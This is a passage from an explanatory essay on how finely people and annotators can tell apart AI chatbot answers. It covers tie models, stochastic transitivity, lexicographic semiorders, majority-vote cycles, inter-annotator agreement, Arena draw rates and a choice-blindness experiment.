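with the same formula for j beating i, and a tie in all remaining cases. The number τ is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory, because i's lead, after adding noise, must exceed τ before the judge names i the winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, who use the model to train reward models, write it with a parameter θ whose logarithm is τ. When θ is 2, τ is about 0.69, and two equally good answers tie a third of the time. If the scores are 1.2 for "after lunch" and 1.0 for "late in the day", the first wins 38% of the time, loses 29% and ties 33%.

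This is a semiorder with noise. Dividing everything inside the brackets by a noise level b gives the probability σ((s_i − s_j − τ)/b). As b shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a step, and i beats j exactly when its lead is greater than τ, which is the threshold rule with τ in place of δ. With noise, however, τ and δ measure different things. If τ is zero, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and the judge never declares a tie. The judge still has a threshold, because it needs a score difference of about 1.10 to be right 75% of the time.

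Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which a tie is a third outcome with a weight of its own:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j) + ν·e^((s_i + s_j)/2))

The last term in the denominator is the weight of a tie, and ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 1, two equal answers again tie a third of the time, and the sleep answers get 37% wins, 30% losses and 33% ties. These figures are almost the same as Rao and Kupper's, so telling the models apart on this pair would take a great many votes.

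Under Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer who discards the ties and fits Bradley–Terry scores will recover a true score difference of 0.2. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the same procedure gives about 0.27, because the criterion turns proportionally more of the lower-scoring answer's votes into ties. When the scores are 4 apart, Davidson's model still predicts a tie 12% of the time, while Rao and Kupper's predicts one less than 3% of the time. A developer could therefore choose between the models by checking how often annotators declare ties when one answer is clearly better.

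### Transitivity for probabilities

When judgments are noisy, even a judge with perfectly consistent values will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Transitivity then has to be a condition on probabilities. Write P(x, y) for the probability that the judge picks x over y in a forced choice, and suppose that P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half. There are three standard conditions:

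- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(x, z) is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(x, z) is at least as large as the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

Case V and the Bradley–Terry model satisfy the strong condition. In both models, the gap between x and z is the sum of the gap between x and y and the gap between y and z, so it is at least as wide as either, and a wider gap always means a higher probability.

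The strong condition can fail if some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose two plain answers about sleep, x and y, have values of 1 and 0 and dispersions of 1. A technical answer, z, has a value of −0.2 and a dispersion of 3 because annotators find it hard to assess. Under Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, annotators should choose x over y 76% of the time and y over z 53% of the time, but x over z only 65% of the time. The difference in value is largest between x and z, but z's greater dispersion makes that comparison noisier than the one between x and y. The moderate condition still holds, as it always does in Thurstone's model when the impressions are uncorrelated.

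A sharp cutoff violates even the weak condition. Take outputs A, B and C from the previous section, with values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and a threshold of 1. A judge who guesses when there is no visible difference chooses A over B half the time and B over C half the time, so the condition requires the judge to choose A over C at least half the time, but the judge never does. This is intransitive indifference expressed in probabilities. The violation disappears if we apply the condition only to probabilities strictly above one half, as some authors do, because if one output is visibly better than a second, and the second is visibly better than a third, then the first is also visibly better than the third. A smooth curve doesn't have this problem, since the judge chooses each of two outputs exactly half the time only when their values are equal.

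### Is indiscriminability intransitive at all?

Philosophers have argued about the same question for colours and sounds. According to Chuard and Corry's *Looks Non-transitive!*, Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) established the orthodox view that "looks the same as" is intransitive. Their example is three red objects, of which only the first and third look different from each other. Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton disagreed with this view in 1973, and later sceptics included Diana Raffman.

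Fara (2001) defended transitivity in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, arguing that it protects the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too. If thirty patches run from red to yellow and each looks the same as the next, applying the truism repeatedly leads to the conclusion that the yellow patch at the end looks red. As Chuard and Corry understand Fara's solution, at least two neighbours in such a row must look different, even if nobody has noticed.

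Chuard and Corry reply that the truism doesn't require transitivity. Three neighbouring patches can all look red and still form an intransitive triple, and a row with one visible break may still contain such triples. They acknowledge that this may not work for a more exact description, such as "looks exactly the same colour as patch 1". *Perceptual indiscriminability* defends an earlier proof by Crispin Wright, which starts from the fact that changes too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Fara had also argued that if some changes are too small to perceive, this conflicts with our perception of constant motion. In *Indiscriminability and experience of change*, Phillips answers that the two conflict only if experience is a series of still frames, as in a zoetrope.

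Noise could also explain the red objects. Suppose a person calls identical patches "the same" on 70% of glances, and the glances are independent. Given three identical patches, they will call the first and second the same, the second and third the same, and the first and third different about 15% of the time. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Benj Hellie argued in 2005 that noise in colour perception produces apparent violations of transitivity, and that whether they are genuine depends on what "transitivity" means. In *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008), Pelling objects that Hellie doesn't conclusively show colour perception to be inexact, and defends the traditional view "to a certain extent".

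Dzhafarov and Perry go further and deny that there is any empirical evidence for intransitive matching. They define a match as the point at which a person, over many trials, calls the second stimulus greater exactly half the time. Under this definition, each stimulus has only one match, and a chain of matches can't drift. To test this, they showed three participants, including Perry, three circles, each containing a movable dot. The participant moved the dot in one circle until its position seemed to match the dot in another, then matched the dot in the third circle to the one just moved, and so on round the ring for 219 trials per session. If matching were intransitive, the dots should have crept steadily in one direction, but they didn't. Of 108 statistical tests, only two were significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level.

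The experiment is weaker evidence against a sharp cutoff than it seems. A participant who couldn't see any difference within a certain distance of the true match, and stopped at random on either side of it, would also have produced no drift. The experiment also concerned the positions of dots. Dzhafarov and Perry explicitly exclude preferences between things that people can tell apart, and most comparisons of AI outputs involve preferences of this kind.

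Much of the disagreement arises because people have different relations in mind. Dzhafarov and Perry accept that indifference within a band of 25% to 75% is intransitive, but they compare this to calling numerical equality intransitive because approximate equality is. Approximate equality is often the relation that matters to a developer. Anyone who treats a single "about the same" click or a 60–40 split as a tie is using an intransitive relation. Defining a tie as the 50% point avoids this if the curve is smooth, but finding that point takes many votes.

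Noise also makes it harder to order two tied outputs by comparing each with a third. Philosophers call this method triangulation, and Michael Dummett objected in 1975 that it would make people implausibly sharp-eyed. As Morrison presents the argument, a person who can't distinguish positions less than a millimetre apart could use a third position to detect a difference of one nanometre. Morrison says the argument goes wrong because the third item has to be just detectably different from one of the pair and just undetectably different from the other. Close to that boundary, a noisy judge with limited time can't reliably tell which side an item is on.

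Outputs C and C* from the previous section, with values of 1.20 and 1.25, are much harder to tell apart if accuracy falls gradually. Under the sharp cutoff, comparing each of them once with an output at 0.22 was enough. With Thurstone's curve and a 75% threshold of 1, annotators choose C* over that output 75.6% of the time and C over it 74.6% of the time. Detecting this difference at the same significance and power takes about 51,000 votes. Comparing C and C* directly takes about 10,800 votes, with annotators choosing C* about 51.3% of the time.

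## What happens when judgments about several qualities, or from several people, are combined?

When one judge uses one scale with a fixed threshold, wins never form a cycle. But annotators usually care about more than one quality, and developers usually pool the votes of many annotators. Combining qualities or votes can produce strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if every judgment on each scale follows the threshold rule.

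### Accuracy first, then style

Suppose an annotator cares much more about accuracy than about style, but knows that their impressions of accuracy are rough. If one answer is visibly more accurate, they choose it. Otherwise they choose the one with the better style. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder, because the judge moves on to the next quality when the most important one gives no visible winner, much as a dictionary goes by the second letter when the first letters match. If a(x) is the accuracy of answer x and s(x) its style, then

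x ≻ y exactly when a(x) > a(y) + δ, or |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ δ and s(x) > s(y)

In Tversky's example, an employer wants the brighter of two job applicants. IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so if the applicants' scores differ by three points or less, the employer chooses the more experienced one.

The next example uses three answers about sleep, with an accuracy threshold of 1 and the same accuracy values as outputs A, B and C in the earlier sections.

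| Answer | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

The annotator can't see the difference in accuracy between A and B, so they choose A for its style. They choose B over C for the same reason. But C's accuracy is 1.2 higher than A's, a difference they can see, so they choose C over A, and every answer loses to one of the others.

The annotator's accuracy judgments form a semiorder, and their style judgments form a simple ranking. The cycle appears because the annotator uses style to break ties in accuracy, and those ties are not transitive. If all three answers were within one threshold of each other in accuracy, the annotator would always go by style and there would be no cycle. There would also be no cycle if every pair were more than a threshold apart in accuracy, or if the more accurate answers also had the better style.

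With a single scale, a developer could safely keep one output and switch only when another beat it. Here the result of that method depends on the order of the comparisons. If the annotator compares B with C first, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The answer introduced last is always the final choice. Losses can also build up even when the developer requires a clear win at every step, whereas in the earlier example they built up because the developer accepted ties. If each revision reads better than the last but is 0.6 thresholds less accurate, and the annotator prefers it each time, ten revisions will lower accuracy by six thresholds.

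Tversky described a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each of which seems worth its price. After a few more extras the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the basic model.

### Cycles without a sharp threshold

A judge can produce such cycles without having a sharp cutoff. In a more general model of Tversky's, the judge takes the difference d between two answers on each quality, converts it into an advantage with some function φ(d), and adds up the advantages. Suppose φ(d) is d³ for accuracy and d/2 for style. Every difference counts, but small differences in accuracy count for little. A's lead over B in style is worth 0.5 and B's lead in accuracy is worth 0.216, so the judge prefers A. The judge prefers B to C by the same margin. But C's lead over A in accuracy is worth 1.728 and A's lead in style is worth 1, so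 the judge prefers C to A.

Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this model rules out cycles only if every function is a straight line through zero, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. So a judge who compares answers on three qualities and discounts small differences on even one of them will form a cycle on some possible set of answers. When all the functions are straight lines, the model gives the same result as giving each answer an overall mark and comparing the marks, which can't produce a cycle. With only two qualities, the functions may be curved, but they must be identical apart from a change of unit.

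Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare options quality by quality when they see the information one quality at a time. If he was right, a form that asks annotators about accuracy, then completeness, then tone makes cycles more likely, and a checklist might have the same effect on an AI judge.

### Gambles and college applicants

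Tversky wanted to know whether and under what conditions people could be reliably intransitive, not how common this was. The first experiment used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so a one-step difference in the chance was hard to judge. The gambles with better chances also had higher expected values.

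From 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session, Tversky selected the eight who usually chose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the range but the better chance of winning when they were at opposite ends. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between adjacent gambles, but in only 15% of those between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant at the 5% level by Tversky's test for five of the six.

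In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions described ability as the most important factor but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky kept 15 students, estimated each one's threshold for ability, and prepared a new series of applicants in which each differed from the next in ability by less than that threshold. The students chose the less able of two adjacent applicants 78% of the time, but chose the least able applicant over the most able in only 2 of 45 choices. About 31% of all sets of three applicants formed a cycle. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%, while weak stochastic transitivity allows at most about 20%. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few demanded to see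 the record of their choices.

Choosing participants in a separate session is a fair way to find out whether anyone behaves like this, but it can't show how many people do. The number who met the screening criterion also depended on the spacing of the options. When Tversky tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students, 13 met the criterion with the original set and 6 with a set whose steps in probability were twice as large.

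### Changing preferences

Tversky treated a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person whose preferences change can appear intransitive by this rule even if those preferences are transitive at every moment. In their example, a doctoral student meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The adviser always picks the one nearer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the year, the adviser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

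Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a mixture model, in which every choice comes from some ranking without ties, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, which limits the choice probabilities:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would score 1.1 and fail, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

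Six of Tversky's eight students broke this limit, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The result was not significant for the student who chose the larger prize in just 15% of the extreme comparisons (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois, adding a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as sandwiches and paperbacks. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limit significantly.

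These results weaken Tversky's evidence, but they don't show that the students were transitive. A judge who follows the accuracy-then-style rule on A, B and C but slips in a third of the choices will produce the same two-thirds pattern as the adviser and pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of the gambling task and developed a version of Tversky's model that can describe both transitive and intransitive people. However, Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests with risky choices and found few people whose answers fitted any lexicographic semiorder. The rule can produce cycles, but there is little evidence that most people follow it, and most of the evidence concerns gambles, not written answers.

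Forced choices make the question harder to settle. Even a judge who cares only about accuracy and guesses at ties will produce a cycle among A, B and C in a quarter of rounds. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference.

### Majority votes

Three annotators could take the place of the adviser's three weekdays. If one ranks the outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Thresholds can change the result. In the next table the annotators have the same three rankings, but each has a threshold of 1 and can see only the largest gap, between first and last place.

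| Annotator | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Visible preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | A over C |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | B over A |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | C over B |

Each annotator reports two ties and one preference. B now beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by one vote to none, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction. A is slightly better than B for annotators 1 and 3, but neither can detect the difference, so the only vote between A and B comes from annotator 2, for whom B is much better.

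Without a tie button, annotators 1 and 3 would guess between A and B, and B would get two thirds of the votes on average. One output in each of the other two pairs would also average two thirds. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three outputs the same score and predict an even split for every pair, because scores can't form a cycle. Arena pools the votes of people with different tastes, so cycles among models are possible there too.

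A group can also have a clear preference when most of its members see no difference. Suppose A is 0.6 better than B for all of 100 annotators. Eighty-five of them have a threshold of 1 and call the pair a tie, while the other 15 have a threshold of 0.5 and choose A. If those 15 were guessing, they would all agree only about once in 16,000 times. If ties weren't allowed and the 85 guessed, A would get about 57.5% of the votes. In both cases the most sensitive annotators determine the result. This is useful if they are noticing errors, but less useful if they just dislike bullet points.

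### Noticeable steps as a common unit

In a majority vote, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a way to measure strength: treat the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone, and add up the increases. If person i has a latent value uᵢ(x) for outcome x and a threshold δᵢ, the total for x is

u₁(x)/δ₁ + u₂(x)/δ₂ + … + uₙ(x)/δₙ

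In the annotators' table, each output totals 1.8, so all three tie and the cycle disappears. People with smaller thresholds get more weight. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, a disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and an entrance, while a healthy driver may not, so a space near the entrance is worth more steps to the disabled driver.

Two lines of argument lead from thresholds to this sum. *Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) starts from the principle that x is better for society than y if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x. (An extra condition applies when the number of people is odd.) Suppose that two of four people gain exactly one threshold and the other two lose exactly one. The principle would count the change as an improvement if the gains were slightly larger, and as a deterioration if the losses were slightly larger.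 If social welfare changes smoothly, the original change must therefore be neutral. Now suppose that persons 1 and 2 gain one threshold while 3 and 4 lose one, and then 1 and 3 gain one while 2 and 4 lose one. Persons 2 and 3 are back where they started, person 1 is two thresholds up and person 4 is two down. Both changes were neutral, so a gain of two thresholds for one person exactly offsets a loss of two for another.

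Argenziano and Gilboa assume a principle they call Consistency, which says that if only one person's situation changes, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. They also assume that society's preferences form a semiorder. As one person's gain grows, society must therefore start to prefer the change at the same point as that person does. This makes one threshold for any individual worth one threshold for society, whatever the others have, so society's utility is the sum of individual utilities measured in thresholds. The formula is guaranteed only for outcomes that differ by a whole number of thresholds for each person. Argenziano and Gilboa note that a 1990 working paper by Gilboa and Lapson contained a similar result about social choice, but that the version published in 1995 covered only decisions under uncertainty.

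Argenziano and Gilboa disagree with Ng about losses that nobody notices. Suppose everyone gives one person a cent, which none of them misses, and that person becomes rich. Argenziano and Gilboa say that this feels like deception, and that a society which approved every such scheme would go round in a cycle as the recipient changed. The annotators' table has the same structure, in that each switch gives one annotator a noticeable gain of 1.2 and each of the others a loss of 0.6 that they can't notice. Argenziano and Gilboa also object that Ng's principle would allow an unnoticed transfer between two people. Ng replies that the principle would not make one person rich at everyone else's expense, because it requires at least half the people to gain noticeably. Ng also argues that Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum would approve the transfer between two people.

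A more basic objection is that how easily people notice a difference may have little to do with how much it matters. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of allocating an excellent and an ordinary bottle of wine between a connoisseur, who notices many steps between them, and a layperson, who notices none. Maximizing the sum of noticeable steps gives the connoisseur the better bottle, which may reward them for having been rich enough to learn about wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn too. If drinking good wine now makes someone more sensitive later, the total over several years may be higher when the layperson gets some of it. They would therefore add up noticeable steps over people, periods and possible futures.

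Measuring thresholds with a "same" button can cause a similar problem, because people may mistake an annotator's criterion for a threshold. The two annotators in the previous section are equally sensitive, but the one with a criterion of 0.2 would then get five times the weight of the one with a criterion of 1. Forced choices avoid this mistake.

The objection is most serious when a barely noticeable difference has large effects. Two answers about sleep might differ only in the dose they give for a pill, and an annotator might hardly notice, although one dose is dangerous. Defenders can reply that Edgeworth's unit was an increase in pleasure, not a visible change in a text. A reader who takes the wrong dose may lose a great many such units, and the sum should include them all. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires measuring what happens to readers afterwards, and a comparison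 of two answers shows only how different they looked to the annotator. Ng accepts that market data are usually too coarse for such calculations and that experiments may be needed.

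## How small a difference between AI outputs can people detect?

Text quality has no agreed unit. Peirce and Jastrow could make a load 1% heavier, but a researcher who plants an error in a chatbot's answer has no standard way to express how much worse the error makes it, or whether two errors are twice as bad as one.

Researchers therefore estimate the smallest detectable difference indirectly, from the scores people give, the ties they declare and how often they agree with each other. These figures also depend on other things, such as which pairs of outputs people saw.

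### Scores and verdicts from the same person

The most direct evidence comes from people who both scored two answers and compared them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used two candidate answers from each of 100 exchanges in PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. Some raters read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each rater scored both answers from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect") on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. The analysis covered 94 raters, with about nine scores for each answer in each format.

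When raters picked a winner, their own scores for the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. When they declared a tie, their scores differed by 3.3 points for text and 3.9 for audio.

Broukhim and colleagues describe the gaps between winners and losers as "decision thresholds", but an average gap also depends on which pairs the raters see. Suppose every rater has a threshold of exactly 5 points. If they see four pairs with gaps of 2, 10, 60 and 90 points, they will name a winner in the last three, and the average gap for those three will be 53. With the same threshold but gaps of 2, 6, 8 and 10, the average will be 8. Similarly, in the study itself, the average for text fell from 41.7 to 31.9 on a subset of 30 prompts, although there is no reason to think that the raters had become more sensitive.

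The threshold for declaring a tie is the gap at which ties and wins are equally common, so finding it requires knowing how often raters declare a tie at each size of gap. The average gaps for tied pairs allow a rough estimate. If gaps were spread evenly between zero and the point where raters stop declaring ties, an average of 3 to 4 points would put that point at about 7 or 8. But many raters may have given tied answers the same score, and some may have chosen the verdict to match the sliders they had just set. In any case, the result would be the raters' criterion for declaring a tie, not the smallest difference they can notice.

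### One rater against nine

The same study shows how noisy a single rater is. Its measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from differences between raters or from chance. For one rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, which statisticians conventionally call poor. For the average of about nine raters it was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, which is close to good or just inside it. If R is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is

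kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

so three or four raters are enough for moderate reliability, and each additional rater helps less than the one before.

These figures give a rough estimate of the threshold. For one rater of text, the variance from other sources is about three times the variance between answers. If all of it acted as noise in a comparison, Thurstone's Case V would put the 75% threshold at about 1.7 standard deviations of answer quality. Two answers picked at random from the set differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so one rater could not reliably order a typical pair. Averaging nine raters' scores would lower the threshold to about 0.6 standard deviations, which is small enough for the panel to order a typical pair reliably.

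The estimate has errors in both directions. Some raters consistently give higher scores than others. This adds to the variation in scores but cancels out when one rater compares two answers, so the true threshold for a single rater is probably lower than 1.7. But two answers to the same prompt are probably more alike than two picked at random, which would make the typical gap smaller too.

Broukhim and colleagues also checked how often a single rater's scores picked the same winner as the full panel's. They sorted the pairs of answers by the gap between an AI judge's scores for them. One rater matched the panel on 76–78% of prompts where the gap was largest, but only 49–52%, about the rate expected by chance, where it was smallest.

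### How often two people agree

Most datasets don't include scores from nine people, but many report how often two people choose the same answer. This can be turned into an estimate of accuracy. If two judges each pick the better answer with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. Judges who are right 75% of the time, the usual convention for a threshold, therefore agree on only 62.5% of pairs.

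Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier agreement rates of 60% for music, 63% for chatbot answers judged on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 73–77% for summaries. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that people judging 300 pairs of answers agreed almost 80% of the time. The next table converts these rates into accuracy and into gaps under Case V.

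| What people compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Implied gap (in thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 60% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 63% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Summaries | 73–77% | 84–87% | 1.5–1.7 |
| Answers in *TaP* | about 80% | 89% | 1.8 |

On this reading, the typical pair in a preference dataset is between one and two thresholds apart, so near-ties must be common. But the calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake. If two people want different things from an answer, they will disagree even when both can see the difference clearly, and the true gaps will be larger than the table's estimates. Shared habits make the gaps look larger than they are, because two annotators who both favour longer answers will often agree without being accurate.

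An average also mixes easy and hard pairs. Meta separated them in 2023, while training its openly released Llama 2 language models, by having annotators pick the better of two answers and then say how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested how often each predicted the annotators' choices on new pairs from its own category.

| Annotator's description of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model correct | Safety model correct |
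|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Accuracy falls gradually towards 50%, as on a smooth psychometric function. However, these are the accuracies of reward models. A model may be close to chance on the last row because the annotators were guessing, or because they noticed differences that the model can't detect. Meta also found that annotators agreed more on pairs with clearer differences, so guessing probably explains at least part of the decline.

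*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset of graded labels from NVIDIA, which anyone can download. Three to five people judged each of 40,476 pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgments for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. The kappa looks far better than the rates in the first table, but this filtering raised it.

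That filter also limits what later users can learn from the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether strong preferences are more reproducible by holding out one annotator's judgment and comparing it with the others', using only pairs on which the others agreed about the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. But the filter had already removed every pair in which one annotator had a clear preference and another disagreed about the winner, because even scores of +2 and −1 are three points apart. The filter therefore guarantees the perfect agreement, and the 96.35% figure also comes from data with most of the disagreement removed.

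The strength of a label also depends on who collects it. One vendor's annotators judged the English general, science and coding parts of the dataset, and most of their labels were near −2 or +2. Another vendor's annotators judged the multilingual part, and their labels clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. "Slightly better" may therefore not mean the same gap in both parts.

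A dataset with many judgments per pair and no such filter would be more useful for measuring thresholds. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, came closer to this by collecting 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The annotators were widely divided on many pairs. But even 25 judgments leave a lot of uncertainty. If 60% of all possible judges would choose one answer in a forced choice, a group of 25 will give it 13 votes or fewer about a quarter of the time. A divided vote on a metaphor may also reflect different tastes more than difficulty in telling the answers apart.

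### What a draw on Arena measures

Arena has much more data, and its users can declare a tie. The share of ties varies with the dataset and with what analysts count as a tie. *TODO* (2024), which proposes a way to train on ties, reports 29.4% in one released set of conversations. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 30–40% across three released datasets covering text, web search and images.

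The Rao–Kupper model turns a draw rate into a threshold. For two equally strong models, a draw rate t implies

θ = (1 + t) / (1 − t)

and the criterion τ is the logarithm of θ. If 31% of votes are draws, θ is about 1.90 and τ is about 0.64 in log-odds. A model with a lead of that size would win about 65% of votes if users had to choose. Since most Arena pairs are not exactly equal, and unequal models should draw less often, the true criterion under this model would be slightly higher.

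The result depends heavily on how analysts treat votes for "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), an analysis of single-turn votes on search-based answers, 20.5% of votes were ordinary ties and another 11.4% rejected both answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports 18.7% and 17.0% for a more recent set of Arena votes. With the 2026 figures, τ is 0.38 if only ordinary ties count and 0.75 if both kinds do. A user who rejects both answers may well have noticed that one was worse. The 2026 paper also concludes that users' standards have been rising, so the share of "both are bad" votes can change even if the models and users' ability to compare them stay the same.

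Draws may have little to do with how close two models are in strength. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate, on a scale from 0 to 5, the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 votes. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They depended little on the difference between the two models' strength ratings. Even in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, draws were only 4–11% less likely than average. Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are close in strength, but Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5–3% on average, depending on the system.

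Both models have a good chance of giving the same correct answer to an easy question, and a draw between identical answers doesn't measure the user's threshold. But the flat relationship with ratings is weaker evidence against a threshold than it may seem. With τ at 0.64, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 31% draws between equal models and 29% between models whose scores differ by 0.5. If most of the paired models were that close, ratings would have had little effect on draws even if users had a threshold. The effect of difficulty was also limited to the easiest questions, and it relies on an AI model's estimate of what people find difficult.

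In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, however, Lee (2026) found that ties were concentrated among pairs of models with a small winning margin. The two findings can both be true, because Lee averaged over many questions for each pair of models, which removes most of the variation between questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where that variation is large.

A single threshold for all pairs of language models fits Arena votes poorly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to these votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the tie parameter vary with the pair reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Users compare two answers, and the gap between them can be large even when the language models are equally strong, or zero when they are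 not. The figure of 0.64 is best read as a summary of how often Arena users decline to choose, because it depends on their criterion for choosing, the questions they asked and the answers they received.

### Ninety-one per cent of swaps unnoticed

One experiment seems to show that people are far less sensitive than any of these figures suggest. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For each of 20 pairs, participants saw the two answers side by side and chose the better one. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. On four of each participant's ten justification pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

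Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer may come from the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

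The experiment shows that people don't remember well which text they chose, and that they readily accept a choice they didn't make as their own. So when developers ask annotators to explain their choices, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the annotator had those reasons when choosing, or even that they chose that answer.

Participants in the swap experiment never saw the two answers together after the swap, so they had to compare the text on the screen with one they remembered. The experiment therefore doesn't measure side-by-side discrimination. Someone may easily tell two faces apart when they are next to each other and still not notice a swap a moment later. The result also doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants had already made their choices before the swap, so an ordinary dataset would have recorded their actual choices. This matters when interpreting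 Wu's separate experiment on training reward models with corrupted labels.

The 91% may also include people who did notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly said the answer was not the one the participant had selected. Some participants may have noticed something odd and assumed they had misclicked. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, some only in a questionnaire at the end. Some of the written justifications also referred to the answer the participant had originally chosen.

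A better test of discrimination would show participants the same pair again later, with the positions reversed, and count how often they changed their minds. Another figure from Wu's experiment comes closer to this. When participants saw both answers together, they chose the one preferred in the original dataset 56.1% of the time. By the earlier formula, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 67% and a gap of 0.7 thresholds, although the original annotators may have had different instructions or tastes.

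### What makes differences easier or harder to see

#### Similar answers

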